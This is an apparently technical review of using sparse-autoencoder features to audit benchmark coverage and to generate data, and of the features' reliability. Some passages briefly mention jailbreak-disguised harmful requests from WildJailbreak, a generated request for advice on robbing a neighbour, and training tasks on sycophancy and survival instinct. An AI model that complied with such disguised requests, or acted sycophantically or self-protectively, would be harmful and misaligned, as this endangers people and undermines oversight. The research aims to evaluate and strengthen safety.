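*Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss of information. The overlap only weakly supports this advice, because 37% of GSM8K's features do not occur in MATH. The footprint also ignores how often a feature occurs, since a single item is enough to add it. If GSM8K tested a skill hundreds of times and MATH tested it only once, the two would still count as sharing it.

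Two benchmarks can also share features but differ in difficulty. MATH's competition problems are much harder than GSM8K's. Bohacek and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B solved 5.3% of MATH problems and Mistral 7B solved 7.7%. Because both scores are so close to zero, MATH is a poor measure of how weak models differ, and easier questions could separate them better.

The Qwen Team's own training experiments give another reason for caution. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on seven data mixtures and tested the resulting models on benchmarks including GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard stayed between 76.3% and 77.0%, but those on GSM8K ranged from 73.7% to 82.7%. GSM8K therefore detected differences that BIG-Bench Hard did not. The team did not report MATH scores for these models, so it is unclear whether MATH would have detected them too.

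A direct test of whether a suite needs GSM8K would be to rank models with and without it and check whether any decision changes. The team observes that GSM8K scores correlate with scores on many other benchmarks, including some that share few features with it. The team may therefore not need GSM8K to rank its checkpoints, but the evidence for this is the correlation between scores, not the features GSM8K shares with MATH.

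A benchmark can be worth keeping even when other benchmarks predict its scores well. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) measures how well scores on the rest of a suite predict scores on each benchmark. For the three most predictable benchmarks, the others explained 71% to 73% of the variation, leaving more than a quarter unexplained. According to the audit, such a benchmark may also be valuable because it represents abilities that several tests share. The Qwen Team accepts that redundant items can make a score more precise. A developer might reasonably give up that precision for a quick ranking during training, but would have good reason to keep GSM8K when checking whether a new model has become worse at simple arithmetic.

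## Generating new test inputs for uncovered features

Once an audit has produced a list of missing features, a developer could write new items to cover them. The December 2025 preprint by Bohacek and colleagues recommends a four-step workflow for building a custom benchmark:

1. Run Competency Gaps on the benchmark to find its missing and underrepresented features.
2. Ask a language model which of these features are relevant and, if useful, have it group them into themes.
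3. Give the themes to human writers or to a language model that generates new items.
4. Add the new items, rerun the analysis and repeat until the benchmark's coverage is satisfactory.

A language model could write the items from the features' labels, or the developer could steer the model as it writes. Steering adds a feature's direction d, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activation vector h, giving h + αd. This pushes the text towards the feature's subject. But a test item has to activate the feature when the model reads it without steering, so the developer would still have to check each item.

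Bohacek and colleagues did not build a benchmark this way, and both versions of their paper leave the creation of new benchmark data to future work. The June 2026 version also drops the generation and repetition steps from the workflow. They therefore did not measure whether generated items would find errors that existing items miss. Their experiment with foreign names comes closest, but it used one logic problem to check a suspected weakness in the model, not a gap in a benchmark.

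The workflow also stops when coverage is satisfactory. A developer could complete every step without grading a single answer to the new items.

### How FAC Synthesis works

FAC Synthesis, the method introduced in *Less is Enough*, carries out a similar procedure and measures the result, but it produces training data instead of tests. One of its tasks is to train Llama 3.1 8B to recognise toxic requests. The method has six steps:

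1. The researchers choose a reference corpus to represent the task. For toxicity, they used 8,637 examples from a public dataset that includes attempts to provoke harmful answers.
2. They run the texts through the model and a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features. A feature is active on a text if its highest value on any token exceeds a threshold, which is zero by default.
3. GPT-4o mini labels each feature from the ten passages that activate it most strongly and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task.
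4. The researchers list the relevant features that are active in the reference corpus but not in the seed data, the smaller collection they want to improve. For toxicity, there were 214.
5. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from the description. The text that activates the feature most and the one that activates it least become a contrasting pair.
6. The language model sees this pair as examples and writes more candidates. The method discards those that fail to activate the feature, ranks the rest by how strongly they activate it and keeps the top ones.

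For example, one feature was most active on questions about whom or what to rob. GPT-4o mini described it as relating to robbery and burglary, and the method produced a request for advice on stealing from a rich neighbour.

Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) measures how much of the reference corpus's range a dataset reaches:

FAC = |F(generated data)| / |F(reference corpus)|

Here F is the set of relevant features that at least one text in a dataset activates. If the reference corpus activates ten relevant features and the generated data activate eight of them, FAC is 80%.

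The reported percentages appear to count only the missing features. For toxicity, FAC was 81.8%, which matches 175 of the 214 missing features, so the method found no activating text for the other 39. Without the contrasting pairs, it covered 69.6%. Many of the successes were also weak, since raising the activation threshold from zero to one reduced coverage to 45.8%.

Two annotators checked features that GPT-4o mini had selected for three tasks and agreed that 84% to 86% of them were relevant. They did not check the features it had rejected, so the method may have missed some relevant ones. It also cannot identify a feature missing from the seed data if the reference corpus lacks it too.

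### Feature coverage and training results

For toxicity detection, *Less is Enough* reports a correlation of 0.95 between a training set's FAC and the performance of the model trained on it. Performance was measured by AUPRC, which is high when a classifier flags most toxic requests with few false alarms. By contrast, the share of distinct words in a training set correlated negatively with performance (−0.58).

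The paper's text does not give the number of data points behind the 0.95 correlation, but there may be about ten, since its main comparison covers ten training sets. With ten independent points, 0.95 would be compatible with a true correlation between about 0.80 and 0.99. With five, the range would be about 0.42 to nearly 1. One of the points is probably FAC Synthesis, which was designed to raise FAC and also performed best, and a single extreme point can strengthen a correlation considerably.

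The correlations for the other tasks were lower, between 0.72 and 0.88. Two of those tasks, on sycophancy and a model's survival instinct, had only five and seven missing features, so their coverage could take very few values.

In a more direct test, the researchers varied the share of missing features that the generated data targeted. AUPRC was 39.0 for the baseline, 45.6 with 30% of the missing features targeted, 46.6 with 60% and 49.1 with all of them. AUPRC also rose with coverage when they fixed the number of generated examples at 200. Wider coverage seems to help, although targeting the first 30% produced about two-thirds of the total gain.

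After training on 2,000 examples generated by FAC Synthesis, Llama 3 8B won 21.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following with 805 user instructions. MAGPIE, another method of generating training data, achieved a comparable result with 300,000 examples. The researchers took that result from the MAGPIE paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap in efficiency. For a fairer comparison, they also trained models on equal numbers of examples from each method. MAGPIE then won 6.7% and the best competing method won 11.1%, both well below FAC Synthesis.

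The gains were much smaller on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Across three models, accuracy on GSM8K's word problems rose by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and the share of programming problems solved on LiveCodeBench rose by 0 to 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that features from a single layer may not capture abilities that depend on many layers.

The best features sometimes came from a model other than the one being trained. For Qwen2 7B, Llama's features led to better toxicity training data than Qwen's own, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. For Llama, Mistral's features worked best.

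### Features compared with dense clusters

*Less is Enough* argues that features are a better target for coverage than dense clusters, found by running k-means on the model's ordinary activations. Its proof matches each feature to the cluster that most often contains texts activating it, then counts the feature as covered by the clusters if the generated data reach that cluster.

Suppose the texts that activate a robbery feature and those that activate an exam-cheating feature mostly fall in the same cluster. One generated text about robbery reaches that cluster, so both features count as covered, although no text mentions cheating. This is an error under the proof's definition of success, which is activating every feature, so measuring coverage by features avoids it by definition. If success instead meant reaching every cluster, feature coverage would be the approximation, because a dataset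 could activate every feature and still miss a cluster. The support for using features therefore comes from an experiment rather than from the proof.

In that experiment, the researchers generated toxicity data for underrepresented clusters, for randomly chosen features and for missing relevant features:

| Target for new data | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39.0 |
| Dense clusters | 45.6 |
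| Random features | 50.6 |
| Missing relevant features | 62.6 |

The 17-point gap between clusters and missing features may be misleading, because the two scores may come from different training methods. One method updates only the final classification step, and the other also adjusts the rest of the model through small added components. FAC Synthesis scored 49.1 with the first and 62.6 with the second. The paper says its toxicity comparisons use the first method unless otherwise noted, and it does not name a method for the clusters. If the clusters' score of 45.6 comes from the first method, the gap under that method is only 3.5 points.

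The scores of the other data-generation methods do not show which training method produced the clusters' score. It would rank second among the results for the first training method, but close to the bottom among those for the second. The 50.6 for random features probably comes from the second training method, since it is higher than the 49.1 that the full method scored with the first.

Even if all the rows used the same training method, the comparison would not isolate the effect of features. The full method selects features for relevance to toxicity and gives the generator a description of each one. The paper mentions no relevance filter for the clusters and does not explain what information the generator received about each one. A fairer test would apply the same filter to the clusters, describe them equally well, and include clusters of another model's text embeddings.

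Random features also did no better than Alpaca, a simple method that expands a set of instructions by prompting a language model and uses no features. Alpaca scored 50.6 with the second training method. Choosing features that are both missing and relevant therefore seems to matter more than just using features.

### Safety training data in Qwen-Scope

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team used a similar method to generate safety training data for Qwen3-8B. They started with examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, some disguised as jailbreaks. A judge model scored each feature's description for relevance to safety, and the team prioritized relevant features that none of the starting examples activated.

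For each target feature, a language model wrote a direct request and then adversarial versions of it. It also wrote refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The team kept an example only if its prompt activated the target feature.

The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features, so the method can find an activating prompt for almost every target. The same number of examples from WildJailbreak, or of safety-related prompts generated without targeting features, covered far fewer. But the filter selects for exactly what the coverage score measures, so the score is not separate evidence that the data are useful.

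The training results are better evidence. The team trained Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different sets of safety data, then tested it on harmful and harmless requests:

| Safety training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
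| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-driven synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Safety accuracy is the average of the model's success rates on the two kinds of request. Feature-driven data raised it by 5.75 percentage points over untargeted synthetic data and almost matched the result for 120,000 real examples.

The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. After training on feature-driven data, the model complied with harmful requests slightly more often, by four percentage points, although the team had designed the method to teach refusals in rare harmful situations. That increase may be chance. All the rates are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a test with 200 requests of each kind, and four points would then be eight requests. The drop in unnecessary refusals is too large to dismiss as chance.

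The Qwen Team acknowledges that higher feature coverage does not guarantee better behaviour. In their results, the data with nearly complete coverage improved one aspect of safety but not the other.

### What a test item needs

Training data can be useful even if some examples are wrong or unrealistic, because the model learns from all of them together. But in a test, each faulty item can produce a false result.

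A new test input first needs a correct answer. For a safety prompt, this may only mean deciding whether the model should refuse. For a question about compilers or the Cuban Missile Crisis, someone has to verify the answer, because a language model asked to write about an unusual subject may get it wrong. If a model fails on 5% of new questions and 5% of the answer keys are also wrong, about half of the apparent failures will be correct answers marked wrong.

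A developer can avoid some of this work by first searching other benchmarks for questions that activate the missing feature, since existing questions usually come with answers. Bohacek and colleagues suggest using their method to choose benchmarks with the desired coverage.

Each generated item also has to be a plausible input. FAC Synthesis ranks candidates by activation strength, which may favour texts that state their subject bluntly or repeat its typical words, even though real users may raise the same subject indirectly. Similarly, when testers used neuron coverage to guide generation, raising coverage could make the inputs less natural. People who have not seen the activation scores could compare generated items with real requests and remove the unrealistic ones.

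A suite needs items that expose errors. New items can raise feature coverage without finding any failures, as can happen with neuron coverage. FAC requires only one text per feature, which is too little to show that the model handles that feature's subject.

A developer could test the whole workflow by removing every question on one topic, such as trigonometry, from a benchmark with known answers and checking whether the audit reports the topic as missing. They would then generate replacement questions and compare the model's errors on these with its errors on the removed ones. As a baseline, they could have a language model read the reduced benchmark and suggest missing topics without using any features. If it did equally well, the sparse autoencoder would be unnecessary.

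### Relevant items that the filter discards

The activation filter creates a problem that matters more for tests than for training data. A candidate may fail to activate its target feature because the writer missed the subject, because the feature's description is wrong, or because the feature fails to respond to a text that is about its subject. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that researchers use the same kind of check to evaluate descriptions, by generating text from a description and seeing whether the feature activates. A failed candidate is therefore evidence about the feature as well as the text.

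If the features come from the tested model, the filter may remove the test inputs the tester most needs. A model that does not recognise a disguised request for help with a burglary may be more likely to answer it, and its burglary feature may stay inactive. FAC Synthesis and the Qwen Team's method would then discard the request as off target.

Suppose a developer generates 100 valid requests about burglary. The feature activates on 80 of them, and the model wrongly helps with 4 of those. It also wrongly helps with 10 of the other 20. If the developer keeps only the requests that activate the feature, the suite contains 4 of the 14 failures and gives an error rate of 5% instead of 14%.

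To avoid this, a person or a separate model could judge whether each candidate fits the intended subject, without seeing the activations it produces. The developer would keep all valid candidates and record which ones activated the feature. Comparing the error rates of the two groups would show whether the filter would have hidden failures.

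## Experiments on the reliability of sparse-autoencoder features

If a burglary feature stays inactive on requests about burglary, a coverage count will wrongly show that a suite lacks such requests. Features can also differ from one dictionary to the next, carry the wrong label, or not exist for a subject the model represents, and each of these faults affects coverage figures differently.

### Sensitivity

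A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* estimates this by collecting 15 passages that activate a feature and having GPT-4.1 mini write ten more like them. The score is the share of new passages that activate the feature. The prompt leaves out the feature's label because, in early trials, including labels made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think some labels were too general.

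The researchers scored 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of these had labels that accurately predicted when they activated. Of the 1,347, only 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 (1.7%) that activated on at most a fifth.

A low score could mean that GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature, mixed in with control passages, against that feature's original examples. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature, so the low scores were mostly due to the features themselves.

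Suppose a feature activates on 20% of relevant inputs and a suite contains five relevant items. The chance that it activates on none of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the audit would then wrongly mark the subject as missing. If the feature activated on 50% of relevant inputs, the chance would be about 3%, and at 90% it would be one in 100,000. These figures assume that the items are independent. Similar items probably tend to fail together, which would make this error more common.

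Features with a sensitivity of 20% are rare, but they could still account for a large share of the features an audit reports as missing, because those are rare too. Suppose a suite had five relevant items for each of 10,000 features, and 1.7% of the features had a sensitivity of 20%. About 56 features, or 0.6%, would then appear to be missing even though the suite tested every subject. By comparison, Bohacek and colleagues found only about 1% of Llama's features missing from their ten benchmarks. Those benchmarks have far more than five items on many subjects, which lowers the risk of false gaps. The risk stays high for subjects with only a few items, where a tester most needs the audit to be right.

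The experiment also provides little evidence about rare features. The researchers excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text, and any that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Together these rules removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. For example, separate features for algebra and geometry may replace a single mathematics feature. This is called feature splitting, and it means that a coverage percentage depends on the size of the dictionary.

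Suppose a small dictionary has two features, mathematics and cooking. A larger one has five: algebra, geometry, calculus, statistics and cooking. Two suites without any cooking questions would get these results:

| Suite | Coverage, small dictionary | Coverage, large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra only | 50% | 20% |
| All four areas of mathematics | 50% | 80% |

Coverage measured with the small dictionary doesn't distinguish the suites, while the large dictionary gives mathematics four times the weight of cooking. None of these percentages is the true coverage. A tester can compare two suites using the same dictionary, but a figure such as "80% of features covered" means little unless the tester knows how the dictionary divides subjects.

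Splitting does little harm if the narrower features are reliable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse problem. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a feature activated on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead and also carried the information that the word starts with S. The paper calls this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the broad one.

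The information was still in the model, since a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could detect that "short" starts with S. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

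Absorption happens because SAE training favours using few features at once, and one feature that represents both "short" and "starts with S" can replace two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but when the second could occur only alongside the first, it learned a version of the first that switched off whenever the second was present.

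"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in larger and sparser SAEs. Its language-model experiments are about the first letters of words, so the rates for subjects such as algebra could be quite different.

Absorption is worse for a coverage count than random insensitivity because adding more items doesn't help. If an algebra feature has absorbed the mathematics feature, a suite of 500 algebra problems could still leave "mathematics" marked as missing. This is one possible reason a feature labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry" appeared to be missing from a suite that included MATH. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, warns against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is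 absent.

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption and tends to have more sensitive features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. But a smaller dictionary has fewer of the specific features that would help a tester find a particular gap.

### Whether a second dictionary finds the same features

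*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only about 30% of features recur with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose first trained two SAEs on the same activations from a small model, Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize their total similarity.

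Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched the same feature in a second autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a larger dictionary, with 131,000 features, on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

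Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. An audit with a different dictionary might not have listed that subject, whether or not the suite covered it.

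If missing features recurred at the same 30% rate as the rest, only about three in ten entries on an audit's list of gaps would reappear with a second dictionary. The stability checks in Competency Gaps don't test this, because they dropped benchmark items but kept the same dictionary.

Good reconstruction is no guarantee either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the random start. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens or more, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. The features were much slower to match. For Gemma 2 2B, using the same test as Paulo and Belrose, the share of features that matched the reference was:

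| Training tokens | Standard SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Paired features that fail this test can respond to very different inputs. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the small dataset responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever a study draws conclusions from individual features, as a benchmark audit does.

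Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. Their test was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions, and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

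Removing the unstable features also damaged the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the representation space in every run, even though each run divided it up differently. Two dictionaries with different individual features may therefore still contain much of the same information.

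A coverage percentage doesn't benefit from this, because it gives a word-fragment feature as much weight as any other. A tester could train several dictionaries and count only the features that recur. But unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, so this filter would tend to remove rare subjects along with the noise.

### Labels that don't match the feature

Even a sensitive and reproducible feature can mislead a tester if its label is wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the Competency Gaps audit, that was labelled as coffee but activated on coffins, a word that shares only its first few letters with "coffee". A suite with a question about funerals could therefore count as covering coffee. Conversely, if a feature labelled "coffee" responds only to coffee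 prices, a suite full of questions about brewing would appear to have no coffee questions.

Many labels are only moderately accurate. Paulo and Belrose tested the labels of two dictionaries for Pythia 160M. A language model used each label to distinguish 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

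A low score does not show whether the label or the feature is at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people separate the causes. Sometimes the label omits a spelling pattern, topic or tone that the passages share. In other cases the feature activates on passages with nothing in common, or two features divide one concept arbitrarily between them. A tester can rewrite a bad label but should leave an incoherent feature out of the coverage count.

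Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments on SAEs trained on language models with random weights. In several settings, the feature labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A feature with an accurate label may therefore reflect patterns in the text that would be visible without any training, rather than something the tested model has learned. This weakens the main reason for preferring a model's own features to an ordinary text embedding.

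### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and a coverage count misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of this error and more than 90% of its size, so the error is partly systematic. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same contexts as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may still represent the same kinds of test item poorly.

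Developers often report explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that an SAE reproduces. An SAE can score well on this measure even when its features are poor. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features. Three of four leading types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

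*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a single component sometimes dominates the activations. If that component accounts for 90% of the variance, an SAE that reproduces it perfectly but explains only half of the remaining variance still explains 95% of the total.

SAEs are especially likely to lack features for rare subjects. A subject that comes up once in 10 million tokens appears about 50 times in a training set of 500 million, so giving it a feature barely improves overall reconstruction. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes many rare concepts as essentially invisible to general-purpose SAEs for this reason, and proposes training specialised ones on text from a narrow field. This could help a tester who already knows which field to worry about.

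Missing features distort the coverage percentage because they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a model represents 100 subjects and its SAE has features for 80 of them. A suite that activates 72 of those features has a measured coverage of 90%, but its real coverage could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the other 20 subjects it includes. The information about those 20 subjects is in the model's activations and the SAE has lost it, which is a different problem from the model failing to represent a distinction.

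### Measures of dictionary quality

A tester might try to avoid these problems by choosing a good dictionary. The standard set of tests for SAEs is SAEBench, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited in May 2026. The audit reran six SAEBench tests on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores during SAE training, and used artificial data with known features to check whether better dictionaries scored higher.

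The two tests that failed both switch off features related to a concept. One checks whether this affects only that concept, and the other uses it to remove a misleading association. At some settings, sparse autoencoders scored worse on these tests the longer they trained. The most reliable test measures how well a few features can identify a given concept, and it uses 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version.

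Even the better tests were unreliable for comparing similar SAEs. The audit trained four variants of one type of SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those assess reconstruction. The audit did not examine SAEBench's absorption test, and it could not check label scores against known features, because artificial features have no meaning that a label could describe. A high SAEBench score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is suitable for measuring coverage.

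### Known and unknown concepts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, and that their team would give SAE research a lower priority. The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks.

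Linear probes on the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, even on new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could separate them, even in the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

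In an online discussion of these results, Marks objected that the task was not a good test of whether SAEs find clear and complete concepts. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce classifiers that work better on new data. Still, for checking whether a safety suite contains disguised harmful requests, a probe trained on labelled examples is a better detector than a feature with a promising label.

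Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they apply only when the researcher names the concept in advance, as in detecting harmful intent. Many other methods can detect a named concept. SAEs have an advantage when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, one project used SAE features to look for properties of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

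Unreliable features do less damage when researchers use them to generate hypotheses than when they use them for detection. Once a feature has suggested a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers, researchers can test it without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly. This test will usually reveal any error in the feature. Detection has no second step like this, so every error by the feature is an error in the result.

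Whether SAEs have an advantage in discovery is also unsettled. Smith and colleagues found them useful for spotting flaws in their own data, such as formatting that differed between the harmful and harmless requests. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results with simple methods when looking for misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). Of all these tasks, finding such problems in datasets is the closest to auditing a benchmark.

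An audit uses features for both discovery and detection. Listing the subjects a suite lacks is discovery, because the tester doesn't know beforehand what is missing. Someone can check each entry by searching the suite, as Bohacek and colleagues did for the Cuban Missile Crisis, so a faulty feature mostly wastes time. Calculating a coverage percentage or a score for each feature is closer to detection. It relies on thousands of features activating on the right subjects across every item, and nobody checks the individual decisions.

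Searching the suite also catches only subjects that were wrongly listed as gaps. It won't reveal a gap that was left off the list because the dictionary has no feature for the subject or because the feature activated on something else, as the coffee feature did on coffins.

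## Failures that a model's own representation cannot show

A better sparse autoencoder can recover a distinction that a poor one drops, but only if the distinction is present in the model's activations. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that Competency Gaps can detect gaps only for concepts that the model represents in some form and the dictionary captures. A model that fails to represent a distinction is likely to make mistakes that depend on it, so internal clusters may miss some of the failures a tester most wants to find.

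### The argument from identical states

Suppose input x produces the state h(x) at some layer, and the later layers receive no other information about x. The model's answer is then a function of that state, g(h(x)), and so is the input's cluster, c(h(x)). If two inputs x and x′ produce the same state, then:

- g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)), so the model gives both inputs the same answer.
- If the correct answers differ, at least one of the model's answers is wrong.
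- c(h(x)) = c(h(x′)), so the inputs share a cluster, whatever the clustering method and however many clusters the tester asks for.

SAE features are also functions of the state, so each feature is equally active on both inputs. Even if the model samples its answer from a probability distribution, that distribution is the same for both inputs, so the model's average accuracy on the pair can't exceed 50%.

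If a model does not represent which way a dog is facing, one of its clusters might contain 45 photographs of dogs facing left and 5 of dogs facing right. If the model answers "left" for all 50, a tester who picks one photograph at random has a 90% chance of recording a correct answer.

The tester can still find the error by grading more answers. Ten photographs drawn at random from the cluster would include at least one dog facing right 69% of the time. The weighted estimate of the model's overall score stays unbiased. But the clusters don't help the tester find the dogs that face right, so the tester has to sample at random within this cluster.

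Inputs with the same state at one layer may have different states at an earlier one, since two different photographs always differ in their pixels. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of CLIP's image network. The early layers mostly represented colours and simple patterns, the middle layers objects, and the late layers whole scenes. A colour difference missing from a late layer may therefore show up in an early one. Early layers are less promising for the dog photographs, because clusters from those layers might group the photographs by the colour of the grass.

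### Nearly identical states in language models

Exact collisions are very unlikely in most current language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. The proof covers models with smooth components and random starting weights, after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

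The theorem guarantees that two states differ, but not by enough to matter. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of sequences that are identical except that one ends with an extra copy of the last token. It proves that, under an assumption about how the model encodes position, the final states of such a pair become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer.

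Computers store activations with limited precision, so a small enough difference disappears. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, the next value after 1 is about 1.008, so 1.001 and 1.002 both round to 1. The two findings are compatible because the proof that states differ assumes exact arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantization, which stores numbers more coarsely, can create collisions.

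Barbero and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 long rows of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last element. It began to answer "one" when the rows reached about 300 elements. A hint to check carefully helped, and so did using alternating ones and zeros instead. Gemini 1.5 is an old model. The researchers measured internal states in a different model, Gemma 7B, so this failure fits the theory but doesn't prove that merged states caused it.

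Rounding is an extreme case. More often, two states are close but distinct, and the later layers may amplify the difference enough for the model to answer one input correctly and the other wrongly. K-means will usually put both inputs in the same cluster, because the distance between them is small compared with the distances between clusters. A tester who samples for variety may then skip one as a near-duplicate, and will miss the failure if the skipped input is the one the model gets wrong.

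### Where a distinction can be lost

A blind spot in a suite built from internal clusters can have three sources:

- **The pool.** If the pool contains no dogs facing right, no way of grouping it will produce one.
- **The representation.** The pool contains dogs facing both ways, but the model's activations do not distinguish them.
- **The clustering or the dictionary.** The activations distinguish the dogs, but k-means groups them by something else, or the sparse autoencoder has no reliable feature for direction.

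Many of the slices that PlaneSpot merged in Plumb and colleagues' experiments are examples of the last kind.

To tell the sources apart, a tester who suspects that the clusters miss a particular distinction can first search the pool for examples on both sides of it. If there are enough, the tester can label some, train a linear probe on the model's activations and test it on new examples. If the probe works, the activations contain the distinction and the clustering lost it. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the distinction is absent, because the information may be at another layer, in other tokens or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

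This check requires the tester to have a distinction in mind. Finding one that nobody has thought of requires some other source of information.

### Image pairs that CLIP encodes alike

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used a second model as that source. Many models that answer questions about images connect a language model to CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image into vectors. The researchers looked for pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar but DINOv2 represents as different. DINOv2 learns from images without captions and tends to capture more visual detail.

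The researchers took images from two large collections and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They then inspected the pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

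Counting a pair as correct only when both answers are right identifies models that can't tell the two images apart. If the correct answers are opposite and a model gives the same answer for both images, it gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which implies they got at least 91% of the pairs right. In late 2023, every model except GPT-4V and Gemini got less than 25% of the pairs right, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points below people. One version of LLaVA, an open model built on CLIP, scored 5.5%, and its successor LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%.

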